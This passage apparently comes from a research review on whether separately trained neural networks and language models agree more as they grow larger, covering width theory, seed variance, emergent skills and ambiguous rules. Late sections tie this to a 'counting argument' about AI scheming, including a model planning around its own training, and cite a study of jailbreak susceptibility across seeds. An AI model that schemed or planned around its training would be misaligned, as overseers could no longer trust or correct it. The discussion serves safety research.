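The remaining variance comes entirely from the starting function. Geiger and colleagues showed this with 20 networks at each width, trained to sort pictures of clothes into two groups. When they subtracted each network's untrained output from its trained output, the variance fell as 1/n under both kinds of scaling. They did not test other kinds of input either. Under neural-tangent theory, infinitely wide networks have the same kernel whatever their starting weights, and they reach identical functions if the starting output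 is subtracted. The formula from Lee and colleagues shows that ordinary networks do not reach identical functions, although Kirsch (2024) writes in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* that infinitely wide networks do so whatever their starting weights.

The mean-field limit probably describes large pretrained models better than the neural-tangent limit does. Yang and Hu show that a network in the neural-tangent limit gains nothing from pretraining, because its features never change, whereas models such as BERT depend on pretraining. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (2025) also concludes that neural-tangent scaling is not the ideal model of finite networks, and cites evidence that networks with maximal-update scaling stay close to their infinite-width limit through long periods of training. But not every real network uses maximal-update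 scaling. The default scaling in PyTorch, a widely used software library, leads to a neural-tangent kind of limit if the learning rate falls with width fast enough to keep training stable.

### What width does not remove

Even in the most favorable limit, the training path is deterministic only for a given sequence of training examples. A new seed usually changes that sequence too, and therefore the path. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) varies the starting weights and the data order separately in a language model with 300 million parameters, using five runs for each condition. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0076 when only the starting weights changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed, and 0.0082 when both did. If their variances added, changing both would have given about 0.0105. So either source alone produces most of the variation, much as changing a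 single weight did in Jordan's image networks. However, five runs are few for estimating a standard deviation, and the experiment covers only one model size and measures average loss, not behavior on unfamiliar inputs.

Greater width may weaken the effect of data order without removing it. *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations* (Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2023) cites studies of two-layer networks in which finite networks were more sensitive to the randomness of SGD than infinitely wide ones.

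The limit also assumes a fixed training set, optimizer and learning rate. If two developers use different data and settings, the theory gives no reason to expect their models to agree, however wide the models are.

Adding depth can counteract the reduction in variance from adding width. Bordelon and Pehlevan calculated how much finite networks with mean-field scaling fluctuate around their infinite-width limit. To a first approximation, the variance is inversely proportional to width, but the constant of proportionality depends on the network and the data. In two-layer networks, learning features can reduce the variance during training. In deeper networks with strong feature learning, variance in the internal representations can increase greatly from one layer to the next. Larger training sets also increased the effects of finite width in their two-layer model. Developers usually add layers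 and data as they add width, so the variance of real models may not fall in inverse proportion to width.

The approximation has limits. *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* (2025) confirms that outputs fluctuate by about 1/√n with maximal-update scaling, but reports that the internal kernels become random and substantially distorted once the width is only comparable to the number of training examples. Modern language models have widths in the thousands and train on far more examples than that. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) also reports a case, on tasks that require combining learned rules, where more width made small models perform worse while more depth helped.

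### Tests across widths

*Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues, 2023) tested whether real networks come close to the infinite-width limit. It varied the width under maximal-update scaling and compared loss curves and outputs on individual test items. A property counted as consistent if it changed less and less from one width to the next.

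| Data | Training | Width needed for near-consistent behavior |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m, small images | One pass over 5 million images | 128 |
| ImageNet, larger photographs | Four passes, with heavy random alterations to the images | About 512 |
| Wikitext-103, Wikipedia articles | One pass | About 4,000 |

For the image networks, width is the number of channels in a layer, and for the language models it is the length of the vector that represents each token. All three widths are within the range developers use. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had a width of 12,288.

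To isolate the effect of the starting weights, Vyas and colleagues also trained several networks at each width on the same data in the same order. The variance between them fell in proportion to 1/width, as the theory predicts. But at small widths, most of the gap from the widest networks came from an error the narrow networks shared, which Vyas and colleagues call the bias of narrower width. Averaging the outputs of many narrow networks removes their random differences, but the average still performed worse than a single wide network. Runs of a small model can therefore agree with one another and still poorly predict what a larger model will do.

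The consistency weakened with more training. On ImageNet and Wikitext-103, the narrow networks gradually fell behind the wide ones, so the width needed to match the limit grew with training time. Consistency also weakened when the networks were trained on the same data many times. In one experiment, half of the training labels were random, and the variance between seeds was much larger than with clean labels. Vyas and colleagues caution that they compared widths at a fixed training time and make no claim about increasing both together. Developers of large models usually increase both, so it is unclear how much of the result applies to those models. The study didn't test out-of-distribution inputs, because all the test items came from the same datasets as the training data.

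Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, came closer to doing so. They studied the boundaries between the regions of image space that a network assigns to different classes. They took the plane that passes through three CIFAR-10 training images, where each point is a blend of the images, for example part frog and part bird. Two networks classify 2,500 points on the plane, and the reproducibility score is the share of points on which they agree, averaged over 500 planes.

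Among several types of network trained five times each, the widest, a WideResNet with 30 times the standard number of channels, was the most reproducible. In a separate experiment, Somepalli and colleagues varied the width of one design, ResNet-18, from 1 to 64 channels in its first layers. Reproducibility was high for very narrow networks, dropped at a width of about 10, and then rose again. The drop came near the interpolation threshold, the size at which a network can only just fit all its training data. Near that threshold, the regions of inputs that the network assigned to each class broke into many small fragments, which differed from run to run. The drop was much deeper when 20% of the training labels were wrong, but a small one appeared even with clean labels.

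Keeping the starting weights fixed and varying the sample of training data instead produced a similar curve. Width thus also seems to reduce the variation caused by the choice of training data, which the infinite-width theory doesn't cover. Reproducibility also depended on the optimizer. For a ResNet-18 of standard width, it was 79.8% with Adam, 83.7% with SGD, and 87.2% with a variant of SGD designed to find flatter regions of the loss landscape.

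Blends of training images are unusual, but they are close to the training data and have no correct label. The score is also not corrected for chance agreement, and networks with fewer, larger regions have less boundary along which to disagree. Somepalli and colleagues also looked at images further from the data, made by shuffling pixels or drawing them at random. Each network tended to assign nearly all of these to one or two classes, such as "bird" for one design and "frog" or "automobile" for another. They showed this only in pictures and did not measure whether different seeds chose the same classes.

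### Width and unfamiliar images

Kirsch tested clearly out-of-distribution inputs. He trained networks with two hidden layers on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and made the hidden layers up to 64 times wider. At each width he trained ten networks from different starting weights, then tested them on new digits, on pictures of clothes (Fashion-MNIST), and on photographs of house numbers (SVHN). He measured disagreement by

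I = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction),

where H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. If half the networks are certain an image is a 3 and half are certain it is an 8, the average prediction is 50–50 and I is 0.69, using natural logarithms. If every network gives both digits 50%, I is 0, because they are all unsure in the same way.

Disagreement fell on all the test sets as the networks got wider. Accuracy on the digits stayed about the same, so higher accuracy doesn't explain the fall. The fall was largest on familiar digits but still clear on clothes and house numbers. An image of a shirt has no right answer among the ten digits, so the wider networks agreed more even where the training data didn't determine an answer. These results are direct evidence that width can reduce run-to-run variance on unfamiliar inputs, though only for small networks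 on an easy task.

Kirsch proposes that a wide network acts like an average of many smaller ones. To show what averaging does by itself, he took 24 image networks trained on CIFAR-10, divided them into groups, and averaged the predictions within each group. As the groups grew from one network to twelve, their averaged predictions disagreed less on pictures of house numbers, which were unfamiliar to the networks, although the individual networks had not changed. He then searched inside his widest digit network for ten sub-networks that each fit the training data while differing as much as possible. They disagreed nearly as much as ten separately trained networks of that width, so a single wide network can contain parts that would give different answers on unfamiliar inputs. Because he was looking for parts that differed, this doesn't show that the full network works by averaging them, and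 Kirsch says other explanations are possible.

Graph neural networks, which process data about connected things such as sensors on a road network, can also agree strongly on shifted inputs. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that networks with independent starting weights barely disagreed, even on shifted inputs where their errors grew. Combining them improved a standard measure of predictive accuracy by less than 3% on those inputs. The networks had different weights but computed nearly the same function, so comparing runs would have done little to reveal the additional errors. The paper didn't compare networks of different widths.

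## What repeated pretraining runs show at different sizes

The theory that predicts smaller differences between larger networks describes idealized networks, and most tests of it used small image networks. To test it on language models, researchers have to pretrain models of more than one size, each from several seeds. This is expensive, so most of these experiments involve models far smaller than those now in use. In the largest comparison, from 2026, which includes models of up to 9.7 billion parameters, disagreement between seeds falls only slowly as models grow.

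### Scores of models above one billion parameters

In an early experiment with large models, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten models of 7 billion parameters each on the same 210 billion tokens in the same order, varying only the starting weights. Their paper, *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, compares the models only by their benchmark scores. The standard deviation of the final scores was 0.12 percentage points on HellaSwag (about 10,000 questions that ask for the most likely continuation of a passage), 0.87 points on ARC-Challenge (about 1,200 science questions) and 1.75 points on HumanEval (164 programming problems). The spread tended to be largest on small test sets, which would be expected if much of it was noise from the choice of items.

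Madaan and colleagues trained these models at only one size and did not report how often the models gave the same answers. Later experiments above one billion parameters have similar limits. *Physics of Language Models*, a 2025 paper on model design, reports that accuracy varied greatly across eight seeds of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, even when the order of the data was fixed, though HellaSwag scores were fairly stable. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports average scores of 54.0%, 54.3% and 54.5% across a set of benchmarks for three seeds of a 3-billion-parameter model. On BLiMP, which tests whether a model gives the grammatical sentence in a pair the higher probability, the same seeds differed by up to 1.6 points. These experiments used different data and training lengths, so their figures can't establish a trend with size.

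### Agreement on individual answers

Smaller models have been trained enough times to compare their answers one by one. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine new runs to the existing one at each of five sizes of Pythia: 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Every run took 143,000 training steps on the Pile, a collection of English documents with about 300 billion tokens. Each new seed changed the starting weights. It also changed the contents of the training sequences, because the software shuffles documents before joining them into fixed-length sequences.

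Van der Wal and colleagues used Cohen's kappa to compare each run's multiple-choice answers with those of seed 0. Agreement peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000, and stayed there until the end. The peak came before most of the improvement in accuracy. They suspect that all the runs were choosing the same wrong default answer at that point, which would mean that learning made their answers less alike.

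They describe this pattern for the models as a group and report no trend in agreement with size. A modest rise in agreement with size would have been hard to interpret, because larger models were more accurate on the easier benchmarks and this kind of kappa tends to rise with accuracy. On the harder benchmarks, models of every size did no better than guessing.

Van der Wal and colleagues compared accuracy on four benchmarks within each size and found only two of the fifty runs more than two standard deviations from the mean. Both were runs of the largest model, which has 410 million parameters. In both, the training loss spiked and accuracy dropped suddenly. Statistics of the models' weights had departed from the usual course long before accuracy fell.

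Two runs are too few to show that larger models are less stable. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) screened Pythia runs differently, discarding those whose loss on recent web text was clearly above the median for their size. They kept eight of the ten runs at 410 million parameters but only six of the ten at 14 million. The test in *PolyPythias* compares each run with the spread at its own size, so it can miss bad runs at a size where several runs went badly.

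### How agreement changes during training

Fehlauer and colleagues instead compared the models' probabilities, using the expected KL divergence between five seeds at each of the same five sizes. Their main test text was 4,662 tokens from the Pile's validation set, held-out text from the same collection as the training data. Disagreement went through four phases.

| Phase | Training steps | Disagreement between seeds | What the models are doing |
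|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 to 16 | Low, almost unchanged | Giving every token nearly equal probability |
| Sharp convergence | 16 to 256 | Falls sharply | Learning how common each token is, whatever the context |
| Sharp divergence | 256 to 2,000 | Rises sharply | Starting to use context, each run in its own way |
| Slow reconvergence | From 2,000 | Falls slowly, faster in larger models | Getting better at using information from earlier in the passage |

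The loss fell almost continuously through all four phases, so during the third phase every run was getting better at predicting text while the runs became less similar to one another.

In the last phase, the larger models reconverged faster, while disagreement between the smallest models mostly leveled off. The smallest ended with about as much disagreement as they had started with. One of the five seeds at 410 million parameters was one of the two unusual runs in *PolyPythias*. It probably increased the measured disagreement at that size, so size may reduce disagreement more among runs that trained normally.

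The same phases appeared on BLiMP. Disagreement between separately pretrained copies of BERT also rose and then slowly fell, but Fehlauer and colleagues lacked the early checkpoints needed to look for the first two phases.

The gap between runs varied widely by kind of word, which the average over all tokens doesn't show. Runs ended up close together on frequent tokens and on function words such as determiners and prepositions, but stayed further apart on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, they were further apart after training than before it.

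Untrained networks have learned nothing to disagree about, so the comparison with them is less dramatic than it sounds. But the final disagreement does mean that the runs learned different expectations about rare tokens, rather than simply remaining unsure about them.

Rare tokens are the closest thing in this experiment to unfamiliar inputs. A model sees few examples of when a rare token occurs, so the data do less to determine its predictions there. The underdetermination premise is also about behavior that the data do little to determine. But these tokens appeared in ordinary passages from the same collection as the training data, so the result shows that runs can differ where training examples are few, but doesn't show how they would behave on a new kind of text.

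### What the gain from averaging shows

Another way to measure disagreement between runs is to average their predictions and see how much the average improves on a typical run. If the runs all made the same predictions, averaging would change nothing.

Suppose S runs give the next token t the probabilities q₁(t) to q_S(t). One common method averages the logarithms of these probabilities and rescales the result:

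q̄(t) = (1/Z) × [ q₁(t) × q₂(t) × … × q_S(t) ]^(1/S),

where Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. A model's loss on a token is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave that token. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

loss of the averaged model = average loss of the runs + log Z.

Z is less than 1 unless all the runs make the same prediction, so log Z is negative and averaging lowers the loss by −log Z. This amount is the same whichever token actually comes next. It also equals the average KL divergence from the averaged prediction to the individual runs:

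average of KL(q̄, qₛ) = sum over t of q̄(t) × [ log q̄(t) − average of log qₛ(t) ] = −log Z.

The expression in square brackets equals −log Z for every token, so the weighted sum does too. For example, if one run gives two words 50% each and another gives them 90% and 10%, the averaged prediction is 75% and 25%. Whichever word comes next, the loss of the averaged prediction is 0.11 lower (using natural logarithms) than the average of the two runs' losses. The gain from averaging therefore directly measures how much the runs disagree, as Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out.

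This lets us reinterpret the results of *Pre-training under infinite compute*, which studies how to get the most from a small amount of text. Its best single model with 300 million parameters had a loss of 3.57, and the average of eight such models had a loss of 3.32. The eight used settings chosen to suit averaging rather than the best settings for a single model, so their individual losses should have been no lower than 3.57. That puts the average KL divergence at no less than about 0.25. Yet the loss of single runs varied by only about 0.008 between seeds. Runs with almost the same loss were therefore making quite different predictions for individual tokens, much as Jordan's image networks did.

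The study also estimated the loss with unlimited computing power. At 300 million parameters, averaging an unlimited number of runs would bring the loss down to 3.27, 0.30 below the best single model. If the models were also unlimited in size, averaging would give 3.17, against 3.43 for a single model. The gap narrows only from 0.30 to 0.26, so on these estimates disagreement between runs hardly shrinks with size.

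This doesn't contradict the theory that infinitely wide networks agree, because the study falls outside the theory's conditions. Its models trained on only 200 million tokens of text, repeated many times, in a different order for each seed. The study extrapolated the limits from four model sizes, the largest with 1.4 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about very large models.

### Disagreement up to 9.7 billion parameters

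Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used the same measure to track disagreement over a much wider range of model sizes. Besides Pythia, they used models from *DataDecide* (2025) and Delphi. The *DataDecide* models come in 14 sizes and were trained on 25 datasets. Delphi, a series by the open research project Marin, has three seeds at each of eleven sizes, from 447 million to 9.7 billion parameters. They tested the models on 96 passages of web text collected in August 2026, which the models were unlikely to have seen in training.

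Disagreement followed a power law. It was roughly proportional to N^(−γ), where N is the number of parameters and γ is a constant for each family. The table shows how much averaging would reduce the loss per byte of text, adjusted for the number of runs. The last column is calculated from γ.

| Family | Sizes | At the smallest | At the largest | γ | Growth in N that halves disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
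| Pythia | 14M to 405M | 0.047 | 0.030 | 0.14 | About 150 times |
| DataDecide, web text | 76M to 1.3B | 0.034 | 0.021 | 0.16 | About 70 times |
| DataDecide, mixed sources | 191M to 1.3B | 0.027 | 0.020 | 0.15 | About 95 times |
| Delphi | 447M to 9.7B | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.20 | About 32 times |

A model with ten times the parameters therefore has between 27% and 37% less disagreement. This is clear evidence that larger models vary less on ordinary text, but the decline is slower than we would expect from a simple reading of the theory. If depth grows in proportion to width, the number of parameters, N, grows roughly as the cube of the width. A variance proportional to 1/width would then fall as N^(−1/3), halving with every eightfold increase in parameters. The comparison is rough but reasonable, because the gain from averaging behaves like a variance when predictions are close together.

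Some of the decline may also come from other things that change with size, such as the amount of training text. The smallest Delphi model trained on 1.2 billion tokens and the largest on 160 billion. The Pythia models all trained on the same amount, and their disagreement fell more slowly with size. To separate the effects of size and data, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained small models to predict text byte by byte. Beyond a modest amount of data, more training changed disagreement very little. But these models had at most 170 million parameters, so the result may not apply to Delphi.

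Disagreement between runs also fell more slowly than error as models grew. No model can predict text perfectly, so some loss is unavoidable. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated this minimum and calculated how much of the remaining, avoidable loss came from disagreement between runs and would disappear if many runs were averaged. From the smallest to the largest models, this share rose from 9.3% to 14.4% for Delphi and from 8.1% to 11.7% for Pythia. The minimum is hard to estimate, and with the lowest value they consider plausible, the Delphi share would rise only from about 7.6% to 8.7%.

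By the same figures, averaging over seeds would leave more than 85% of the avoidable loss in place, even at 9.7 billion parameters. The runs therefore have most of their errors in common, and comparing seeds would not reveal those errors.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues sorted tokens by difficulty, measured by a separate model's uncertainty, and followed the same tokens across the Pythia sizes. As size increased, disagreement fell quickly on easy tokens but much more slowly on hard ones, so hard tokens made up a growing share of the total. This fits what Fehlauer and colleagues found for rare tokens, and it means an average over ordinary text may overstate how closely larger models agree where the data give less guidance.

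All these comparisons use runs that are separate from the start. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues had their small models share the first half of training, the models disagreed about 63% less than fully separate runs did. This supports McCoy and colleagues' guess that their BERT copies would have varied more if each had had its own pretraining run.

### Results on less familiar inputs

Most of this evidence concerns familiar material. The Pile's validation set comes from the same sources as the training data, and the web text from 2026 is new but of a familiar kind. The benchmarks have their own formats, but they mostly test everyday language and common knowledge.

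The main exception is a test by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues on chess game records, folk tunes in text notation, chemical formulas written as strings, and mathematical proofs in the programming language Lean. Disagreement between seeds was higher on this material than on web text, in some cases several times higher. It still fell approximately as a power law as models grew, at a rate that depended on the material. So size seems to reduce variation on less familiar text too.

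This test is weaker than one on inputs that training left out. It used only 32 passages of each kind, and Ravanbakhsh and colleagues don't assume that the models had never seen similar text. Delphi's training data, for instance, included code and mathematics. The test also measures next-token predictions, which may not reflect how a model would act in an unfamiliar situation.

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring such behavior. It compares models that were pretrained from different seeds and then given the same safety training. The correlation between their refusal patterns was 0.78 at 150 million parameters, 0.77 at 300 million and 0.81 at one billion, so it showed no steady trend with size.

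## Skills that only some runs learn

Disagreement between runs, averaged over ordinary text, falls slowly as language models grow, but this average can obscure a skill that only some runs learn. When models are too small for the skill, run-to-run variance on it is low because every run fails. The variance rises at sizes where some runs succeed, and falls again once nearly all of them do. On a single skill, larger models can therefore vary more than smaller ones.

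### Adding longer numbers

Addition is a convenient test because researchers can make the inputs unfamiliar by using longer numbers. In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, the kind of network most language models use, to add numbers of up to 40 digits. They wrote the digits in reverse so that a model could start with the units and carry as it went. They also put a letter before each digit to mark its position. Ten runs with the same data order but different starting weights all reached nearly zero training loss and added numbers of familiar length perfectly. On 100-digit numbers, the best run was right more than 98% of the time, but accuracy varied widely from run to run.

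In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained models on a similar task at many sizes, with 200 seeds at each size. The training sums had up to 35 digits and the test sums had 40. One series of models had six layers and varied in width from 1 to 12 attention heads per layer, the components that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on. The other series had eight heads per layer and varied in depth from 1 to 12 layers.

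At the smallest sizes, every run failed on the longer sums. When the models reached two heads or three layers, a separate cluster of successful runs suddenly appeared. The results were then bimodal, with few runs between the two groups. As the models grew further, more runs succeeded. Most succeeded at the largest sizes, although some still failed.

Apart from the jump from two layers to three, the share of runs with more than 20% accuracy rose gradually with model size. Researchers who train one model at each size would instead see accuracy jump at whatever size their own run happened to succeed, and might wrongly conclude that smaller models can't learn the skill.

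The scoring could create the two clusters, because one wrong digit makes a whole answer wrong. If a model gets each of 40 digits right 90% of the time, independently, it gets only 1.5% of answers right. At 99% per digit, it gets 67% right. A small difference between runs could therefore look like the difference between failure and success. To check this, Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with the loss on the worst token of each answer, averaged over answers, which has no all-or-nothing threshold. The runs still formed two clusters.

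The share of successful runs doesn't always rise with size. On a second task, counting from one number to another, average accuracy first fell and then rose as the models got wider. The successful runs kept improving with width, so the average fell because fewer runs succeeded.

### The size of the rise and fall

Suppose a share p of runs succeeds, and the average accuracy of the successful runs is higher than that of the failed runs by d. The overall average then lies (1 − p)d below the successful runs and pd above the failed ones. Squaring these distances and weighting them by the share of runs in each cluster gives the variance between clusters:

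p(1 − p)²d² + (1 − p)p²d² = d²p(1 − p).

If successful runs score 95% and failed runs score 5%, then d = 0.9 and the variance is 0.81p(1 − p). If two runs are picked at random, the probability that one succeeded and the other failed is 2p(1 − p).

| Share of runs that succeed | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between clusters | Chance that two runs land in different clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
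| 0% | 5% | 0 | 0% |
| 10% | 14% | 0.27 | 18% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.45 | 50% |
| 95% | 90.5% | 0.20 | 9.5% |
| 100% | 95% | 0 | 0% |

A standard deviation of 0.45 is 45 percentage points, whereas the benchmark scores of the 7-billion-parameter models in the previous section had standard deviations of less than two points. Any spread within each cluster would add to these figures. The variance is the same when 5% of runs succeed as when 95% do, so we can't tell from it whether a skill is rare or nearly universal.

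A small number of seeds can miss the minority cluster. If 95% of runs succeed, there is a 77% chance that the first five all will, and it would take 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. A summary figure such as the median can also hide a failure that did occur. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues, 2023) reports the median of five seeds for image models fine-tuned to judge whether two objects were identical. Most seeds of the best design were nearly perfect on unfamiliar kinds of object, but one did much worse.

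### Relearning multiple choice

Repeated pretraining is expensive, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it by starting from two published models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, which have about 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They randomized the weights of the final attention layer and of the output head, which turns the model's internal representation into probabilities for the next token. They then trained all the weights on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. They made 80 such copies of each model for the main comparison.

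When MMLU questions made up 10% of the data, the 0.5B copies split into two clusters. One cluster scored close to 0%, below the 25% expected from guessing, because its copies did not follow the multiple-choice format. The other scored 25% or more. The 1.5B copies all scored around 25% or higher.

More MMLU data had much the same effect as a larger model. With 5% MMLU data, most of the 0.5B copies scored near zero, and with more than 20%, all 80 copies scored around 25% or higher. The 1.5B model, tested with 20 seeds per mixture, also produced two clusters of scores, but at lower proportions of MMLU data, so it needed less of that data to get past the range where runs diverged. Part of this advantage may have come from longer training, since the larger model made five passes through the data and the smaller one made two.

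This procedure only approximates full retraining, because all copies of a model started from mostly the same pretrained weights, much as the BERT copies did. The copies here were also relearning a format the original model already knew. The variation between them may therefore differ from the variation between runs that learn the skill for the first time.

The 1.5B copies could have similar scores without giving the same answers. Zhao and colleagues found that the copies formed clusters when compared by their loss on MMLU answers, which the accuracy scores had not revealed. The copies' training loss formed one smooth cluster, so a study that tracked only average training loss would have missed the split.

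### Different skills, different sizes

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the same pattern in separately pretrained models, using the ten Pythia runs at each of five sizes. In one task, a model sees a string of numbers, then the same string without its last number, and has to supply the missing number. Some runs of the smaller models never learned this, but all ten runs succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. The larger models also learned it earlier on average.

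This result comes from a single example. When Baherwani and colleagues tested the 410-million-parameter models on several copying examples, only seven of the ten runs appear to have solved all of them.

Another task requires the model to keep track of names. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". At around 124 million parameters, most runs still couldn't do this. Nearly all runs at roughly the same size can therefore have one skill while only a minority have another, so there is no single size at which runs start to agree on everything.

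Baherwani and colleagues also studied what changes when a run acquires a skill, by comparing the last saved version of a model without the skill to the first version with it. They made up to 16 attention heads in the earlier version use the later version's attention patterns, meaning which tokens each head focused on. This recovered most of the improvement. The earlier version could already do much of the remaining computation, but it had not yet learned which tokens to focus on.

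This suggests why larger models succeed more often. In a post about the work, *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026) compares attention heads to lottery tickets, since each is another chance to find the right pattern. As a simplified illustration, suppose any one of H heads could find it alone, independently and with probability 5%. The chance that at least one does is then

p = 1 − 0.95^H.

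This gives 5% for one head, 51% for 14 heads and 95% for 60. With clusters 0.9 apart, the standard deviation between runs would rise from 0.20 to 0.45 and then fall back to 0.20. Real heads aren't independent, and copying required at least two with complementary patterns, but the example shows how adding units can raise the variance before lowering it. In the theory of wide networks, random differences average out because each unit has only a tiny effect on the output, whereas here one head's success can change the result completely.

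Baherwani and colleagues tested this idea on two artificial tasks and found that adding heads consistently improved performance on both. Their experiments with language models covered only simple skills in models with fewer than one billion parameters.

### Training data that fit two rules

On the addition task, the failed runs lack a skill. Runs can also differ because the training data fit two rules equally well, and some runs learn one rule while others learn the other. This second case is closer to the underdetermination premise, because each run may apply its rule competently.

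In *Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) built such a case with strings of parentheses. Under a counting rule, a string is valid if it has as many closing parentheses as opening ones. Under a nesting rule, each closing parenthesis must also match an earlier opening one. Every training string satisfied both rules, like "(())", or neither, like "(()". The test strings, such as "())(", satisfied only the counting rule. Li and colleagues trained 270 small transformers with various designs and seeds, which followed different rules on the test strings. LSTMs, an older type of network, consistently favored the nesting rule, so how much the same training data determines a network's behavior on unfamiliar strings can depend on the network's design.

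*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025), a later paper on this set of transformers, gives the results by depth. All the networks were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings. Of the 90 with one layer, 61 applied the counting rule to every test string, and none learned the nesting rule. Networks with two or three layers could learn either rule, and the three-layer networks varied widely from run to run. Twenty of them followed the counting rule on more than 90% of the test strings, while 13 followed the nesting rule on at least 90%.

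The number of attention heads made no significant difference, but Li and colleagues kept the total number of parameters the same when they changed it, so this did not test the effect of larger networks. Weight decay, a standard technique that keeps weights small, made runs more alike. All 60 one-layer networks trained with it learned to count, while 18 of the 30 trained without it judged the test strings by their first symbol, a shortcut they did not rely on for familiar strings. Weight decay favored counting in one- and three-layer networks but nesting in two-layer networks, so it could make runs more consistent without making them follow the intended rule.

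Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, studied a similar ambiguity in English grammar. Their models learned to turn statements into questions, which could be done by moving either the first auxiliary verb to the front or the main clause's auxiliary. Both rules give the right question for "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", because the first auxiliary is also the main clause's. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", only the main-clause rule works, and moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" All the question examples in training fit both rules.

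The models also practiced copying statements, and the kind of statement affected which rule they learned. Without statements like the second one, where a clause interrupts the main sentence, all 50 seeds failed to learn the correct rule. When all the copied statements were like that, most seeds learned it. With some mixtures, the runs that stabilized scored either nearly 0% or nearly 100% on the unfamiliar sentences, while others kept switching between the rules during training. All 50 seeds were perfect on familiar sentences whatever the mixture.

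The variety of sentence structures mattered too. Training was unstable when the copied statements had 5 to 20 different structures, but reliably settled on one rule when they had at least 50. This supports McCoy and colleagues' suggestion that the BERT copies that diverged on HANS would have been more consistent if trained on more kinds of sentence. It also shows that more varied data can reduce variance between runs without a larger model.

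Zhao and colleagues later varied the size of models on this question task, with 80 seeds per setting and 90% of the copied statements favoring the correct rule. The three-layer models clustered around 70% accuracy on the unfamiliar sentences, and few followed either rule throughout. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0%. The larger models each followed one rule more consistently, but they differed more from each other. The experiment stopped at six layers, so it doesn't show whether still larger models would all learn the same rule.

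### New abilities in larger models

Average disagreement can fall with size even while individual skills go through this rise and fall. For example, a test might have one yes-or-no question for each of 100 skills. In a small model, half of the runs have learned each of 20 skills, and all the runs agree on the other 80. Two runs disagree half the time on each of the 20 questions, so they disagree on 10% of the test on average. In a larger model, all the runs have learned those 20 skills, but only half have learned each of 10 new ones that no small model had. Overall disagreement has fallen to 5%, but disagreement on the 10 new skills has risen from zero to 50%.

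So if variance between runs falls with model size for one skill, that doesn't show it also falls for behaviors that larger models are only starting to learn. This matters for the counting argument because scheming would require abilities that small models lack, such as understanding their own training and planning around it. Experiments on simpler skills in smaller models can't show whether different runs would produce similar behavior once models had those abilities.

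These experiments don't show that goals would split in the same way. The addition task has one correct method, and larger models found it more often. In the grammar experiment, the training questions fit two rules, and the larger models still split between them. If a model's goals are more like the grammar rules, greater ability alone may not make runs converge on the same goals.

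## Whether fine-tuned copies of larger models agree more

Copies fine-tuned from one pretrained model share most of their training, which is a reason to expect them to behave alike, but experiments don't consistently show that they agree more as the model gets larger. In BERT, changing the fine-tuning seed caused more variation in the larger versions. The few repeated fine-tunes of models with billions of parameters give mixed results.

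### Pretraining seeds and fine-tuning seeds

Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) compared the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning seeds in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* They pretrained BERT ten times at each of five sizes, then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times on each of three tasks, for a total of 50 fine-tuning runs per size and task.

For one test item, let c be 1 if a run gets it right and 0 if not. If P is the pretraining seed and F the fine-tuning seed, the variance of c across all the runs splits into two parts:

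Var(c) = Var over P of [ average of c over F ] + average over P of [ Var of c over F ].

The first part, the pretraining variance, is large when fine-tuned copies of some pretrained models usually get the item right and copies of others usually get it wrong. The second part, the fine-tuning variance, is large when some copies of the same pretrained model get the item right and others get it wrong.

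Suppose half of all runs get an item right. If every copy of five of the ten pretrained models gets it right and every copy of the other five gets it wrong, all the variance comes from pretraining. If copies of every pretrained model get it right half the time, all the variance comes from fine-tuning. With only five copies per pretrained model, each model's average is noisy. This noise would inflate the pretraining variance, so Zhong and colleagues estimated the noise and subtracted it.

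The table gives their results on MNLI, averaged over test items. The error rate, the total and the error consistency are calculated from their figures.

| BERT size | Layers | Error rate | Pretraining variance | Fine-tuning variance | Total variance | Error consistency, same pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini | 4 | 25.6% | 0.017 | 0.036 | 0.053 | 0.81 |
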